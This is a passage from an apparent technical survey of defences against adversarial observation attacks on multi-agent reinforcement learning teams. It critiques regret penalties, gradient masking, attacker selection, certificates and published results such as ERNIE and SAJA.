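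The researchers' choice of which agents to report also favours high scores. They first picked agents from the hyperparameter search by clean return, then tested them against 40 Robust SARSA attackers and discarded those that did badly. They tested the rest against the full set of attackers and reported the best, so each result describes a selected agent rather than a typical training run. The adaptive method may have benefited more from this selection, because its search covered 16 combinations of learning rate and cap at each tolerance, compared with four fixed values of λ.

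Computation is a smaller concern. RaC-SA added about 19 minutes to a 2.2-hour training run, and RaC-Radial added 29 minutes to a 2.5-hour run. A team could use the same update with the gap in its shared return, estimating that gap by running short attacks during training instead of using a loose bound. The estimate would miss any harm those attacks failed to find.

### Harmless and disastrous changes of action

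A consistency penalty takes no account of whether a change of action is harmless or disastrous.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that regularisation makes successful attacks rarer but no less damaging. They tested this in a highway simulator, where every method scored about 22 without an attack. The attacker chose when to strike and made six to eight attempts. Only 5% of attempts changed the action of an agent trained with RADIAL, yet its score fell to 4.16. The same attack changed the action of their own method, RAD-PPO, 10% of the time, but RAD-PPO still scored 18.

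The RADIAL result is hard to explain by successful attacks alone. If the six attempts are per episode, a 5% success rate means 0.3 changed actions per episode. To produce the observed fall, each changed action would have to lower the score by about 60 points, nearly three times the clean score. The objection also fits RADIAL poorly, because RADIAL gives more weight to actions with large advantages. It fits SA-PPO better, but the study did not test SA-PPO.

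The alternative is to penalise regret, the difference between the agent's value without an attack and with one. RAD-PPO minimises an approximation:

δ(z) = R(z, a) − min over s near z of R(s, a) + γE[δ(z′)]

Here z is the observation, a is the action the policy takes, and s ranges over the true states that an attacker could have disguised as z. Suppose following another car closely earns 1 if the observed distance is right and −10 if the true distance is slightly shorter, so the immediate regret is 11. An empty lane that earns 0.8 in either case has no regret. RAD-DRN, the Q-learning version of the method, scores each action as V − βδ, where V is the value and δ is the regret. With β = 0.1 and only one step to consider, following closely scores −0.1 and the empty lane scores 0.8, so the agent changes lanes.

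On the highway task, a learned attacker reduced RADIAL's score from 28.6 to 2.4 but lowered RAD-PPO's only from 21.0 to 20.6. RAD-PPO's advantage was smaller on the simulated robots. Under an attack that changes the robot's action as much as possible, it beat RADIAL by 382 points on Hopper, 232 on HalfCheetah and 27 on Walker2d, but without an attack its returns were 264 to 508 points lower than RADIAL's.

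The method also needs the reward in nearby states that the agent is not in. When rewards are rare, most comparisons between these rewards are zero, and RAD-DRN struggled in such games. The same problem would arise for a team that earns a shared reward only for reaching its goals.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) defines the counterfactual error as the agent's value without an attack minus its value under attack, given its belief about the true state. The trainable version has nearly the same form as δ(z), but subtracts the average reward under that belief instead of the minimum reward over nearby states. PPO then uses the ordinary advantage minus λδ, so the defender still has to choose the weight λ.

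The belief assumes that an attacker prefers disguises that change the agent's action. The simpler version, A2B, gives each nearby state s a weight proportional to exp(KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|z))). If two states have divergences of 0 and 2, the second gets 88% of the weight. The other version, A3B, lowers a state's weight if the attacker could have found a more disruptive disguise for it than z.

A3B did better than RADIAL under every attack in the robot tests. On Walker2d, its return was 5,341 without an attack, compared with RADIAL's 5,251, and 4,931 against a PA-AD attacker, compared with RADIAL's 3,703. These returns under attack cannot be compared directly with those in other papers, because RADIAL's return on Walker2d under PA-AD was 1,353 in the ICLR paper and 824 in Andam and colleagues' much larger search for attackers.

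Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham acknowledge that their belief depends on KL divergence to measure attack strength. The belief can therefore give most of the weight to a state where a large change of action is harmless, and too little to one where a smaller change causes a crash. Both methods also compare rewards step by step and largely leave out how a mistake changes later states. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham bound the resulting error, but for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative once an attack can change the next-state distribution by about 1% in total variation.

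The best reply to the objection is that a policy can account for consequences and still need consistency. Andam and colleagues added the SA-PPO penalty to two methods that account for consequences. The cells show the worst returns under attack.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO penalty alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with the SA-PPO penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
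| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with the SA-PPO penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |

Adding the penalty improved both methods on all three robots. The objection also has some support, because the combinations beat the penalty alone in five of six comparisons, most clearly on Walker2d. The exception is RADIAL on Hopper, where the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes.

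A defender could also weight each state's penalty by how much the available actions differ in value. In a team, a central critic that compares one agent's alternative actions, as in COMA, could supply that weight. None of these papers tests the idea, and errors in the critic's estimates would remove protection from states that need it.

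## Testing whether the defence holds

Attacks can prove that a team is fragile, but not that it is robust. If a perturbation within the budget cuts the team's success rate to 40%, its worst-case success rate is 40% or lower. But even if ten attacks fail, an eleventh may succeed. A good test therefore combines attacks with different weaknesses, so that a defence that defeats one attack only by exploiting its weakness is likely to fail against another.

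### The order of the tests

Before running any attack, the tester should define the threat, including the norm, the budget ε, the limits on each feature, how many agents the attacker can reach, and whether that group can change during an episode. The tester should also state which policy is under test, because a team that samples its actions is a different target from one that takes the top-ranked action, even with identical weights.

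The attacks then run from cheap to expensive:

1. Random noise within the budget gives a baseline that every deliberate attack should beat.
2. FGSM takes one gradient step on each attacked observation.
3. PGD takes many steps from several random starts. The tester adds steps and starts until the results stop getting worse.
4. Transferred attacks compute perturbations on another network, such as the undefended team's, and apply them to the defended team.
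5. Gradient-free attacks use only the policy's outputs, keeping whichever trial perturbations do the most harm.
6. Adaptive attackers train against the defended team itself.

The results should include clean performance and the mean and worst results across attacks, each with a confidence interval. For a success rate p over n independent episodes, the 95% interval is about ±1.96√(p(1−p)/n). At 60% success, this is about ±10 percentage points over 100 episodes and ±3 over 1,000. Four robots in one episode are not four independent trials, because one jam can stop them all. The interval also excludes variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

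The team's mean success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. If the team succeeds 90% of the time under each of four attacks and 20% under a fifth, the mean is 76%. Adding ten mild noise settings at 95% raises it to 89%, although the team is no safer. The worst result, by contrast, tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy averages. Rerunning the strongest attack on new episodes corrects this.

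An attacker may also choose a different attack for each starting position. If two attacks each defeat the team from a different 20% of starts, the team succeeds from 80% of starts against either attack alone, but from only 60% when the attacker can pick the more effective attack for each start.

### Gradient masking

A smoothness penalty shrinks the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow. A small gradient may mean that the policy is insensitive to perturbations, or that harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them, which is called gradient masking. The penalty can fall in either case, so a falling penalty does not show which one has occurred.

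Extreme confidence is one cause. In the two-action example with z = 2, multiplying the weights by ten raised z to 20 without changing any decision. The preferred action's probability is then about two billionths below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A program that differentiates the logarithm of this rounded probability gets a gradient of zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which is also zero, so the observation doesn't change. Using z itself as the loss restores a useful gradient.

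A network can also be flat at the clean observation and steep a short distance away. Suppose the preferred action's lead over the others is constant until one feature has moved by 0.08 in either direction, and then disappears. Under a budget of 0.1, a gradient attack that starts at the clean observation never moves because the gradient there is zero, while uniform noise on that feature changes the action 20% of the time.

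Several patterns in the results suggest masking, although each can have another cause.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more harm than many | A longer search should find something at least as bad | The attack's loss does not match lost return |
| Transferred attacks do more harm than direct ones | Direct attacks use the target's own network | The direct attack relies on poor value estimates |
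| A larger budget does no more harm | It allows everything the smaller budget allows | The team already fails completely |
| Random noise does more harm than gradients | The gradient should give a better direction | The gradient attack has too few steps or starts |

Comparing the attacks on a fixed set of stored observations helps to separate these causes, because the team's later behaviour cannot affect the comparison. On such a set, a search that keeps its best perturbation should never do worse with more steps. This check would help to explain why FGSM sometimes did more harm than PGD to Ahmed's robots. Another check is to raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole observation. If the team still succeeds at a task that requires observations, the attack is not working.

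Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a larger attack budget did not always do more harm. When their attack targeted two or three agents on a six-agent team, it did the most harm at a budget of about 0.06. The team had no smoothness penalty, so errors in the attack's estimates are a more likely explanation than masking. Under either explanation, the true worst case at a larger budget is at least as bad as the one at 0.06.

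### A changed action may do no harm

Some attacks search for the perturbation that changes the policy's output most, which is the same search used to compute a worst-case consistency penalty. These attacks directly test whether the penalty worked, but the largest change in action isn't necessarily the most harmful, and teammates may compensate for an agent's mistake.

Testing with too few kinds of attack can make an unsafe team look safe. Zhu and colleagues attacked three of six agents in a team trained with MAPPO-Lag, a safety-constrained form of MAPPO. Neither random noise nor an attack that changed those agents' actions as much as possible caused any safety violations. An attack guided by the predicted safety cost, and designed to allow for the other agents' responses, raised the measured cost from 0 to 21.4.

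### Attackers that learn

Single-agent studies often use three learned attackers. One of them, Robust SARSA, uses a gradient search to steer the agent towards actions with low estimated values. This takes account of consequences, but the estimates come from the agent's ordinary behaviour, so Robust SARSA does not plan a series of attacks.

SA-RL trains a second policy to output the perturbation itself, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own reward. This policy can plan over an episode and does not need the agent's gradients, which makes it a useful check for gradient masking. However, it must choose a number for every entry of the observation. PA-AD makes learning easier by training a policy to choose how the agent's action should change, then using a gradient search to find the perturbation. Masking can defeat both this search and the one in Robust SARSA.

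A learned attacker is not necessarily strong. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested ATLA's attacker, the team counterpart of SA-RL, on two of the eight agents in a QMIX team. The team still won 81% of its StarCraft games, compared with 13% under FGSM. The paper attributes this to the size of the attacker's output. Another possible reason is that the attacker had trained to perturb all eight agents at once.

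Andam and colleagues found that learned attackers were sensitive to their settings, so they trained 2,328 of them for each defence on each simulated robot. There were 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, which matches 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. Each sweep of 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and testing eight defences on three robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the time to train the defended agents.

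PA-AD used 68% of that computing time but found the lowest return in only 3 of the 24 combinations of defence and robot. Robust SARSA found it in 13 and SA-RL in 8. Still, leaving out any one attack family could have changed the conclusions. On HalfCheetah, for example, the adaptive RaC-Radial defence narrowly beat RADIAL with the SA-PPO penalty under Robust SARSA, but trailed it by almost 900 points under SA-RL.

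Andam and colleagues report that earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. If only 1% of possible attackers can find a particular weakness, there is a 74% chance that 30 random attackers will all miss it. With 216, the chance falls to 11%. A tester with little computing time should therefore spread it across attacker families and tune each one, instead of training many similar attackers.

### Which agents to attack

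In a multi-agent setting, the tester must also choose which agents to attack. A team of eight has 28 possible pairs, so running a sweep of 1,382 CPU-hours for each pair would take nearly 39,000 CPU-hours.

At each step, the attack in the critical-agent study searches for the agents and actions that would most reduce an estimate of the team's value, then perturbs those agents' observations. This avoids retraining for every group. The other attacks in the comparison chose random victims at each step. The table gives QMIX win rates with an l∞ budget of 0.1.

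| StarCraft map | Agents attacked | FGSM, random agents | PA-AD, random agents | Critical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 1 | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 8m | 2 | 42% | 52% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 1 | 65% | 87% | 52% |
| 2s3z | 2 | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 1 | 65% | 65% | 32% |
| 3s5z | 2 | 13% | 10% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 1 | 61% | 48% | 35% |
| 3s6z | 2 | 6% | 16% | 6% |

Each result comes from 32 games, so a 65% win rate has a margin of error of about ±17 points. The advantage of choosing critical agents is clearest on 3s5z with one victim. On 8m, where all units are the same type, the single-victim results are too close to tell apart. The study reports that random noise sometimes helped the team, but some of those gains, such as a rise from 97% to 100%, amount to a single game.

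The strength of the attack also depends on the value estimate that guides it. VDN, a method that adds up the agents' Q-values, won 68% of its 8m games when the attack used an estimate learned from VDN's own play, but only 29% when the same kind of attack used an estimate learned from a QMIX team. The direct test missed a serious weakness because its estimate was poor, and gradient masking isn't needed to explain this.

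Attacking more agents usually causes more harm, but the harm can grow more slowly than the theoretical bound. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the immediate rise in expected safety cost that grows with the square of the number of attacked agents, m. They suggest that reaching more agents may therefore matter more than increasing the attack budget.

The square of m comes from a loose step in the published proof, which multiplies the combined change in all m agents' action distributions by the largest effect of changing all m actions, so the factor m appears twice. Suppose instead that an attack changes each agent's action distribution by at most Lε in total variation, and that changing one agent's action alters the expected cost by at most B. Replacing the agents' distributions one at a time then gives a total change in expected cost of at most mLεB. For WCMASAC, another safety-constrained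 method, the measured cost rose by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 with one, two and three victims, nearly in proportion to the number of victims.

### Messages and moments

When agents communicate, an attacker can also alter their messages. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked the messages received by one agent at a time in five navigation, pursuit and traffic environments. They used the size of the loss gradient to choose which agent and messages to attack, and when. They also compared the usual objective, making the agent abandon its preferred action, with objectives that push it towards the actions it values least.

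The attacks by Standen and colleagues did the most harm in half of 30 scenarios, where they beat the baselines by an average of 42%. Other attacks did more harm in the other half, so testing a single choice of messages and moments is not enough. Some teams did better under attack than without it, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the teams were poorly trained. Their method ranks messages by gradient size, so it will overlook the most dangerous messages if training with a smoothness penalty has masked those messages' gradients.

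Perturbations may also persist over time. A misaligned sensor gives similar errors from one step to the next, and repeated small pushes in one direction may unbalance a robot more than pushes that alternate. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, model this for single agents by adding a second limit:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

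They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. With ε = 0.1, an error in one feature would then need at least ten steps to move from +0.1 to −0.1.

The second limit only removes options from the attacker, so a perfect attacker could never do more harm with it than without it. But an agent trained with WocaR-RL did worse when the limit was strict (ε̄ = 0.02) than when it was looser. The less restricted attackers had failed to find the worst case, probably because they had more possibilities to search. A test should therefore include attackers with and without the second limit, even if real perturbations need not be correlated.

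### Safety costs as well as reward

A team can keep earning its usual reward while behaving dangerously. Zhu and colleagues measured both reward and dangerous behaviour on a simulated robot-hand task with six agents. The table shows the results of their cost-guided attack on three randomly chosen agents, with a budget of 0.06.

| Training method | Reward, clean → attacked | Safety cost, clean → attacked |
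|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 → 538 | 66.1 → 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 → 627 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 633 → 635 | 7.2 → 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 → 552 | 26.9 → 46.8 |

A robustness gap based on reward would be slightly negative for all four teams, which would make them look perfectly robust. Reward can rise under attack because safety training often gives up some reward to avoid danger, and an attack can undo this. On a six-agent HalfCheetah task, an attack that aimed for high reward raised the safety cost more than the attacks that aimed for high cost.

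Testers should record collisions, broken limits and other safety costs separately from reward. A run of 100 episodes without a violation is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be about 3% per episode.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers every perturbation in a stated set, including those that no attack has found. With convex relaxation, for example, if the lowest possible score of the preferred action exceeds the highest possible score of every other action, no allowed perturbation can change the agent's choice. Gradient masking cannot invalidate this result, because the result does not depend on searching for an attack.

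The guarantee usually certifies one agent's decision at one observation. It can extend to a whole episode if the agents have no memory and always take their top-ranked action. If every decision that would be attacked is certified in an episode run without the attack, the attack can't change the first joint action, so the next state is also unchanged, and the same holds for each later step. The share of unattacked episodes that succeed and have all of these decisions certified is therefore a lower bound on the success rate under attack, apart from sampling error.

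That limit can be low even when most decisions have certificates. If each of the 256 decisions in an episode independently has a 99% chance of being certified, only 8% of episodes will be fully certified. At 99.9%, the share rises to 77%. Agents with memory need certificates that also cover perturbations to their earlier observations.

A certificate also covers only one exact policy, as with the voting version of Ahmed's robots, and only one kind of attack. For example, a certificate for altered observations does not cover altered actions.

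### Checklist for a published claim

- The paper gives the norm, budget and feature limits, and the attacks respect them.
- It states how many agents are under attack, how the attacker chooses them, and whether the choice can change during an episode.
- The tested policy is the one that would run in practice, including its memory, any filter, and its way of choosing actions.
- On the same observations, PGD does at least as well as FGSM, and larger budgets do at least as much harm.
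- Transferred and gradient-free attacks do not reveal weaknesses that direct attacks missed.
- At least one attacker trained against this particular defence, with the same number of victims as in the test, and did more harm than simpler attacks.
- The tests cover correlated perturbations and, where agents communicate, altered messages.
- Clean, mean and worst results have intervals, and the final episodes are separate from those used to choose the policy or tune the attacks.
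- The results cover several training runs and show whether the reported agent is typical or the best. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained ten agents per configuration and reported the one with median robustness.
- The undefended team had as much training as the defended one.
- Safety costs appear alongside reward wherever a mistake could cause damage.
- Any certificate names the policy, the set of perturbations, and whether it guarantees one action or the return of a whole episode.

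## What the multi-agent experiments found

Most of the early evidence that smoothness penalties protect teams comes from experiments with random noise, a much weaker test than adversarial attacks. Studies from 2025 use attacks more often, but they tend to test a penalty as one part of a larger method or leave it out of the comparison.

### ERNIE under random noise

Bukharin and colleagues trained teams of agents in an unaltered environment, tested them in altered ones, and repeated this five times for each method. Their main task was traffic control, in which each of four agents operated the lights at one junction of a two-by-two grid. The roads were 400 metres long, and the agents made a decision every second. The reward fell with queues, waiting, delays, emergency stops and light changes, and rose with the number of cars that got through.

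The table gives the average reward for teams trained with COMA. A reward closer to zero is better.

| Training | Unaltered | Observation noise 0.1 | Observation noise 1.0 | Car speed 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 | −108.5 |
| ERNIE without the Stackelberg term | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 | −91.7 |
| ERNIE | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 | −91.7 |

ERNIE beat ordinary COMA in every condition, but it was already 15.6 points ahead in the unaltered environment. With noise of 0.1 the lead grew to 21.7 points, so only about six points of it came from better resistance to noise. With noise of 1.0 the lead shrank to 10.8 points, so heavy noise reduced the ERNIE team's performance more than the undefended team's.

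The penalty may simply have helped the teams learn faster. Each team trained for only five episodes, so a faster learner would look better in every test. Faster learning was also the main purpose of SR²L, the earlier single-agent version of this penalty.

Bukharin and colleagues then copied the four trained agents to fill networks of 16 and 36 junctions. This changes the traffic the agents encounter but does not corrupt their observations.

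| Learner | Training | 16 junctions | 36 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | Ordinary | −402 | −321 |
| QCOMBO | ERNIE without the Stackelberg term | −221 | −213 |
| QCOMBO | ERNIE | −217 | −153 |
| COMA | Ordinary | −384 | −331 |
| COMA | ERNIE without the Stackelberg term | −369 | −319 |
| COMA | ERNIE | −394 | −337 |

The paper states that ERNIE outperformed the baseline on these networks. It did so by a wide margin with QCOMBO, but with COMA the full method did slightly worse than no defence on both networks.

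The other tasks were four small games in which agents move as points on a plane: cooperative navigation, predator-prey, tag and cooperative communication. Under increasing observation noise, ERNIE matched or outperformed ordinary MADDPG in all of them. M3DDPG also gave some protection, although it was not designed for noisy observations.

The mean-field version of ERNIE achieved higher reward than ordinary mean-field training in cooperative navigation, and its reward fell less as noise increased. The paper plots results for three team sizes but lists training settings for four (3, 6, 15 and 30 agents). In the final test, two simulated drones trained with MAPPO had to follow a leader while staying close together, and ERNIE again improved performance under Gaussian noise.

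The only attacker tested in the paper or its appendices changed actions, not observations, making a randomly chosen traffic light take a harmful action 3% or 5% of the time. Teams trained with ERNIE's separate penalty on joint actions kept a higher reward than the two baselines, but this experiment did not test the observation penalty.

### What ERNIE's ablations separate

One baseline replaces the search for the worst perturbation with Gaussian noise. Comparing the two should show whether the search is needed or any consistency penalty would work. The baseline did well when the test also used Gaussian noise and poorly when the cars' speed changed.

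However, the two versions differ in the size of the perturbation as well as its direction. The search stays within the budget ε, while the noise in the appendix comes from a standard normal distribution. For an observation of 16 numbers, that noise has a typical length of about 4, whatever ε is. Scaling the noise to ε would have made a cleaner comparison.

Bukharin and colleagues also trained each method from ten random initialisations and ranked the teams by reward, once with changed car speeds and once with noisy observations. The best teams were equally good under every method, but ERNIE's weaker teams did better than those of the other methods. So the penalty made bad training runs rarer without raising the best result. A defender who has the compute to train ten teams, test them under the expected noise and keep the best might get much of this benefit without a penalty.

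In a smaller test with three seeds, training with the penalty beat training without it when car speeds changed, at every search length and every perturbation budget tested. This suggests that the method does not need careful tuning to improve on the baseline, at least for this kind of change.

The ablation on network width compared policy networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units. The researchers adjusted the penalty for each width until all four did about equally well in a slightly altered environment. As the alteration grew, the networks with 32 and 64 units did worse than those with 128 and 256, which remained about equal to each other.

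This result fits the paper's theorem that wide networks can be both accurate and smooth, but two things weaken the link. Each width was tuned separately, so the narrow networks may have had a different amount of smoothing. The comparison also has no networks trained without a penalty, so it can't rule out that width makes any policy more robust to change.

### Thirteen disturbances

In a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested attackers as well as noise. They report 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 GPU-hours. That total is the product of 5 random seeds, 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 27 test conditions, which implies 3,060 trained teams, each tested under 27 conditions.

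The tasks range from two robot hands passing an object to 38 controllers regulating the voltage of a power network, with drones and road traffic in between. The learning algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. Of the 13 disturbances, six altered observations:

| Type of observation disturbance | All agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
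| Gradient attack that changes the policy's output most | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
| Learned attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |

Six more altered actions in a similar way, and the last changed physical settings of the environment, such as the size of obstacles.

Li and colleagues measured how well each team performed during a disturbance, which they call robustness, and how well it performed afterwards from the state it was left in, which they call resilience. In one example, two drones whose observations were under a gradient attack reached the area around their goals but could not hold their positions. When the attack ended, they flew to their goals normally. (The appendix labels this case "robust but non-resilient", which reverses the two terms.) Resilience helps against brief attacks, but the team needs time to recover, and a crash may end the task first.

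The teams that did best on clean observations also tended to do best under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Similarly, in ERNIE's traffic results, the team that did better on clean observations was ahead under light noise. When the expected errors are small, improving ordinary training may help as much as adding a defence.

Robustness also differed between algorithms. MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations, and MADDPG with disturbed actions. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's result to the noise it adds to its own actions throughout training.

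### Whether robustness carries over

A defender needs fewer tests if teams that resist one disturbance also resist others. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues measured how closely scores under each disturbance correlated with scores under the others. The correlations were significantly lower between different kinds of disturbance (observation, action and environment) than within the same kind. They also differed depending on whether the disturbances affected one agent or all of them.

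The paper describes these disturbances as "uncorrelated", but they are only less correlated. The statistical comparison of one agent with all agents is also doubtful. The reported degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations among 12 disturbances, every cell of a 12 × 12 table. That would count each pair twice and include each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. Counting each pair once would reduce the test statistic from 4.36 to about 2.2, which is not significant.

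The test across kinds of disturbance also seems to count each pair twice. Its result should remain significant after correction, since half the reported statistic of 9.53 is still significant at the 5% level.

These correlations come from ordinary teams with different training settings, not from teams trained against a particular attack. They show that a team that copes with altered actions may be fragile when its observations are altered. This comparison does not address whether a smoothness penalty on observations also protects against other disturbances. It is still safer to test each threat separately.

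### Gains that come from ordinary training choices

The same study gives reason to interpret any claimed defence cautiously, because in half of the 18 tasks, changing one ordinary training setting had a larger effect than changing the learning algorithm. None of these setting changes adds a smoothness penalty.

Li and colleagues first varied one setting at a time. They then combined the best settings for each task and used a regression to find which individual effects carried over to the combination. Comparing the two analyses makes the recommendations look less certain.

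| Setting | Effect on its own | Did the effect carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning rate for the critic than the policy | Helped | Yes |
| Turning off PopArt, which rescales value targets | Helped | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU, an activation with a small slope below zero | Helped | No |
| Turning off generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Helped | No |
| More exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | Helped | No, at the highest setting |
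| Sharing one network between agents | Hurt on average | Yes, where it helped |
| Smaller discount factor | Mixed | Yes, mainly in short episodes |

The paper recommends Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE, although both have significant negative weights in its regression. A defender should treat them as options to test.

Sharing a network also helped in some tasks and hurt in others. It helped in the traffic tasks, where agents are alike. In extra tests on clean observations, sharing raised the average reward on the StarCraft map 3m from 11.6 to 18.6, but lowered the reward from 28,280 to 19,273 on a simulated HalfCheetah robot split between six agents.

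Choosing which saved version of the team to keep also improved the results. Combined with the other settings, it raised robustness by an average of 13.6% and clean performance by 2.9%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the selection used the same scores the study reports, for clean performance, robustness and resilience.

Using the best settings for each task raised clean performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3% without a dedicated defence. Applying these settings to teams trained with ERNIE raised clean performance by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and resilience by 83.0% compared with ERNIE at its default settings.

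Those figures measure the benefit of tuning ERNIE. They do not show how much the penalty contributes, because the comparison has no undefended team with the same settings. If researchers tune their own method and leave the baseline at its defaults, tuning alone could produce an improvement of this size, which they could mistake for the effect of the defence.

### Cars that share camera information

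*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) studies a group of cars crossing an intersection in the CARLA driving simulator. Every car uses the same policy network, which takes in a camera image, five numbers such as speed and steering angle, and features extracted from the neighbouring cars' observations. An attack on one camera can therefore mislead several cars directly, before any of them has made a mistake.

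The penalty is a consistency term that compares the policy's output on clean and attacked inputs:

R = √(½ KL(π(clean inputs) ‖ π(attacked inputs)))

Because of the square root, the pressure to reduce a small difference does not fade, as with the unsquared distance for deterministic policies.

Training repeats FGSM steps intended to make a car accelerate and steer the wrong way, rather than finding the perturbation that maximises R. A perturbation that makes a car brake suddenly in fast traffic could also cause a crash, but this attack is not designed to produce one, so the penalty may not reduce that weakness.

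Wang and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on the loss of value, but the printed bound omits the multiplying constant. Without that constant, the bound fails in the trap environment. The signs also need checking before anyone implements the method. The attack formula as printed lowers the throttle, contrary to its stated aim, and the training objective minimises the PPO term that it should maximise.

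The method also estimates the risk of collision. For two cars on crossing paths, the risk is the time both would be in the area where they could collide at once, divided by the time from the first car's arrival to the last car's departure. If one car would be there from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, they overlap for one second out of three, so the risk is 1/3. A second network predicts future risk. Training rewards each car for its contribution to the team's safety and adds a constraint that keeps the predicted risk low.

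Wang and colleagues report that the cars performed well at intersections both with and without attacks. This is stronger evidence than a noise test because the perturbations came from a gradient-based attack. But the full method also includes risk estimates and safety constraints, which can prevent collisions even if the policy reacts just as strongly to altered images. The results therefore don't show how much the penalty contributed.

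### Penalties compared with learned adversaries

A defender can also train the team against an adversary that learns alongside it, rather than penalise sensitivity. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses an adversary with two parts. A director chooses how the agents' policies should change, and a generator perturbs their observations to cause that change. PA-AD divides the work in much the same way.

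The director's choices are random, which is new. The director is trained both to lower the team's reward and to keep its own choices varied. This is meant to keep the team from learning to defend against only one predictable attack, which the regularised QMIX team apparently did on the map 3m.

Zhou and colleagues report that ATSA was robust to several kinds of observation perturbation in StarCraft II and driving tasks, kept its clean performance, and beat earlier methods. They also prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum. The proof concerns the adversary's learning and does not guarantee the team's performance against other attacks.

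ATSA's results show that training against a varied adversary can work in teams, but showing whether it works better than a smoothness penalty requires testing both defences together in the same experiment. The 2023 QMIX study comes closest to this. Under attack, teams trained with PA-AD did at least as well on every map as those with the ranking penalty and FGSM training, while ATLA training failed. How well the adversary learns therefore matters more than whether the defence uses one.

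Bukharin and colleagues also tested RMA3C, which learns an adversary that perturbs each agent's observations, in particle games. They do not discuss how it compared with ERNIE. These tests used random noise, so they could not show which defence is better against an attacker. In the later StarCraft tests, which used FGSM attacks, ERNIE did worse than training on FGSM examples and no better than training with noise.

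Together, these comparisons favour training on attacked observations for value-based StarCraft teams. There is no equally direct comparison for policy-gradient teams such as MAPPO, where a KL penalty would fit most naturally.

### Attacks on observations and actions together

A defence against altered observations does not prevent an attacker from altering actions. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines both kinds of attack. It first uses gradient steps to perturb the observations of randomly chosen agents, then perturbs the actions that the policies output in response.

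The experiments used predator-prey games with three agents chasing one prey and six agents chasing two. Besides MADDPG, they included FACMAC, which combines the agents' value estimates in a central mixing network. The perturbation budget was 0.02 per entry for observations and 0.05 for actions, with 20 gradient steps for each. The table gives the average reward over five test runs of 500 episodes when the attacker attacks three agents.

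| Team | No attack | Random noise on observations | Gradient attack on observations | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, MADDPG | 134.6 | 129.1 | 131.8 | 127.3 |
| Same, trained with PA-AD | 140.4 | 137.1 | 135.7 | 130.7 |
| Same, trained with ATLA | 122.3 | 121.1 | 119.8 | 113.8 |
| 3 agents, M3DDPG | 136.3 | 132.1 | 136.5 | 127.4 |
| 6 agents, FACMAC | 311.6 | 306.8 | 307.0 | 296.6 |
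| Same, trained with PA-AD | 314.4 | 306.0 | 306.9 | 299.3 |
| Same, trained with ATLA | 316.3 | 306.6 | 313.4 | 306.2 |

Across all of Guo and colleagues' tests, the defended teams lost between 1.8% and 7.0% of their reward under the joint attack. In the three-agent game, the PA-AD team also scored higher than the undefended team under the same attack. These losses are too modest to support the paper's conclusion that existing defences cannot stop the joint attack.

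They also suggest that defended teams may be more vulnerable, because better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients. The PA-AD team lost 9.7 points and the undefended team 7.3, but rewards varied by about 70 points between episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 2.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The observation attack was weak. On the undefended teams, random noise did more harm than the gradient attack in all 12 combinations of team and number of victims, which is a warning sign of a failed attack. The loss function may explain this. It uses the critic's value estimate for the altered observation, although the environment continues from the true state. The attacker can therefore lower the estimate by making the situation look bad, without making the agents do anything harmful.

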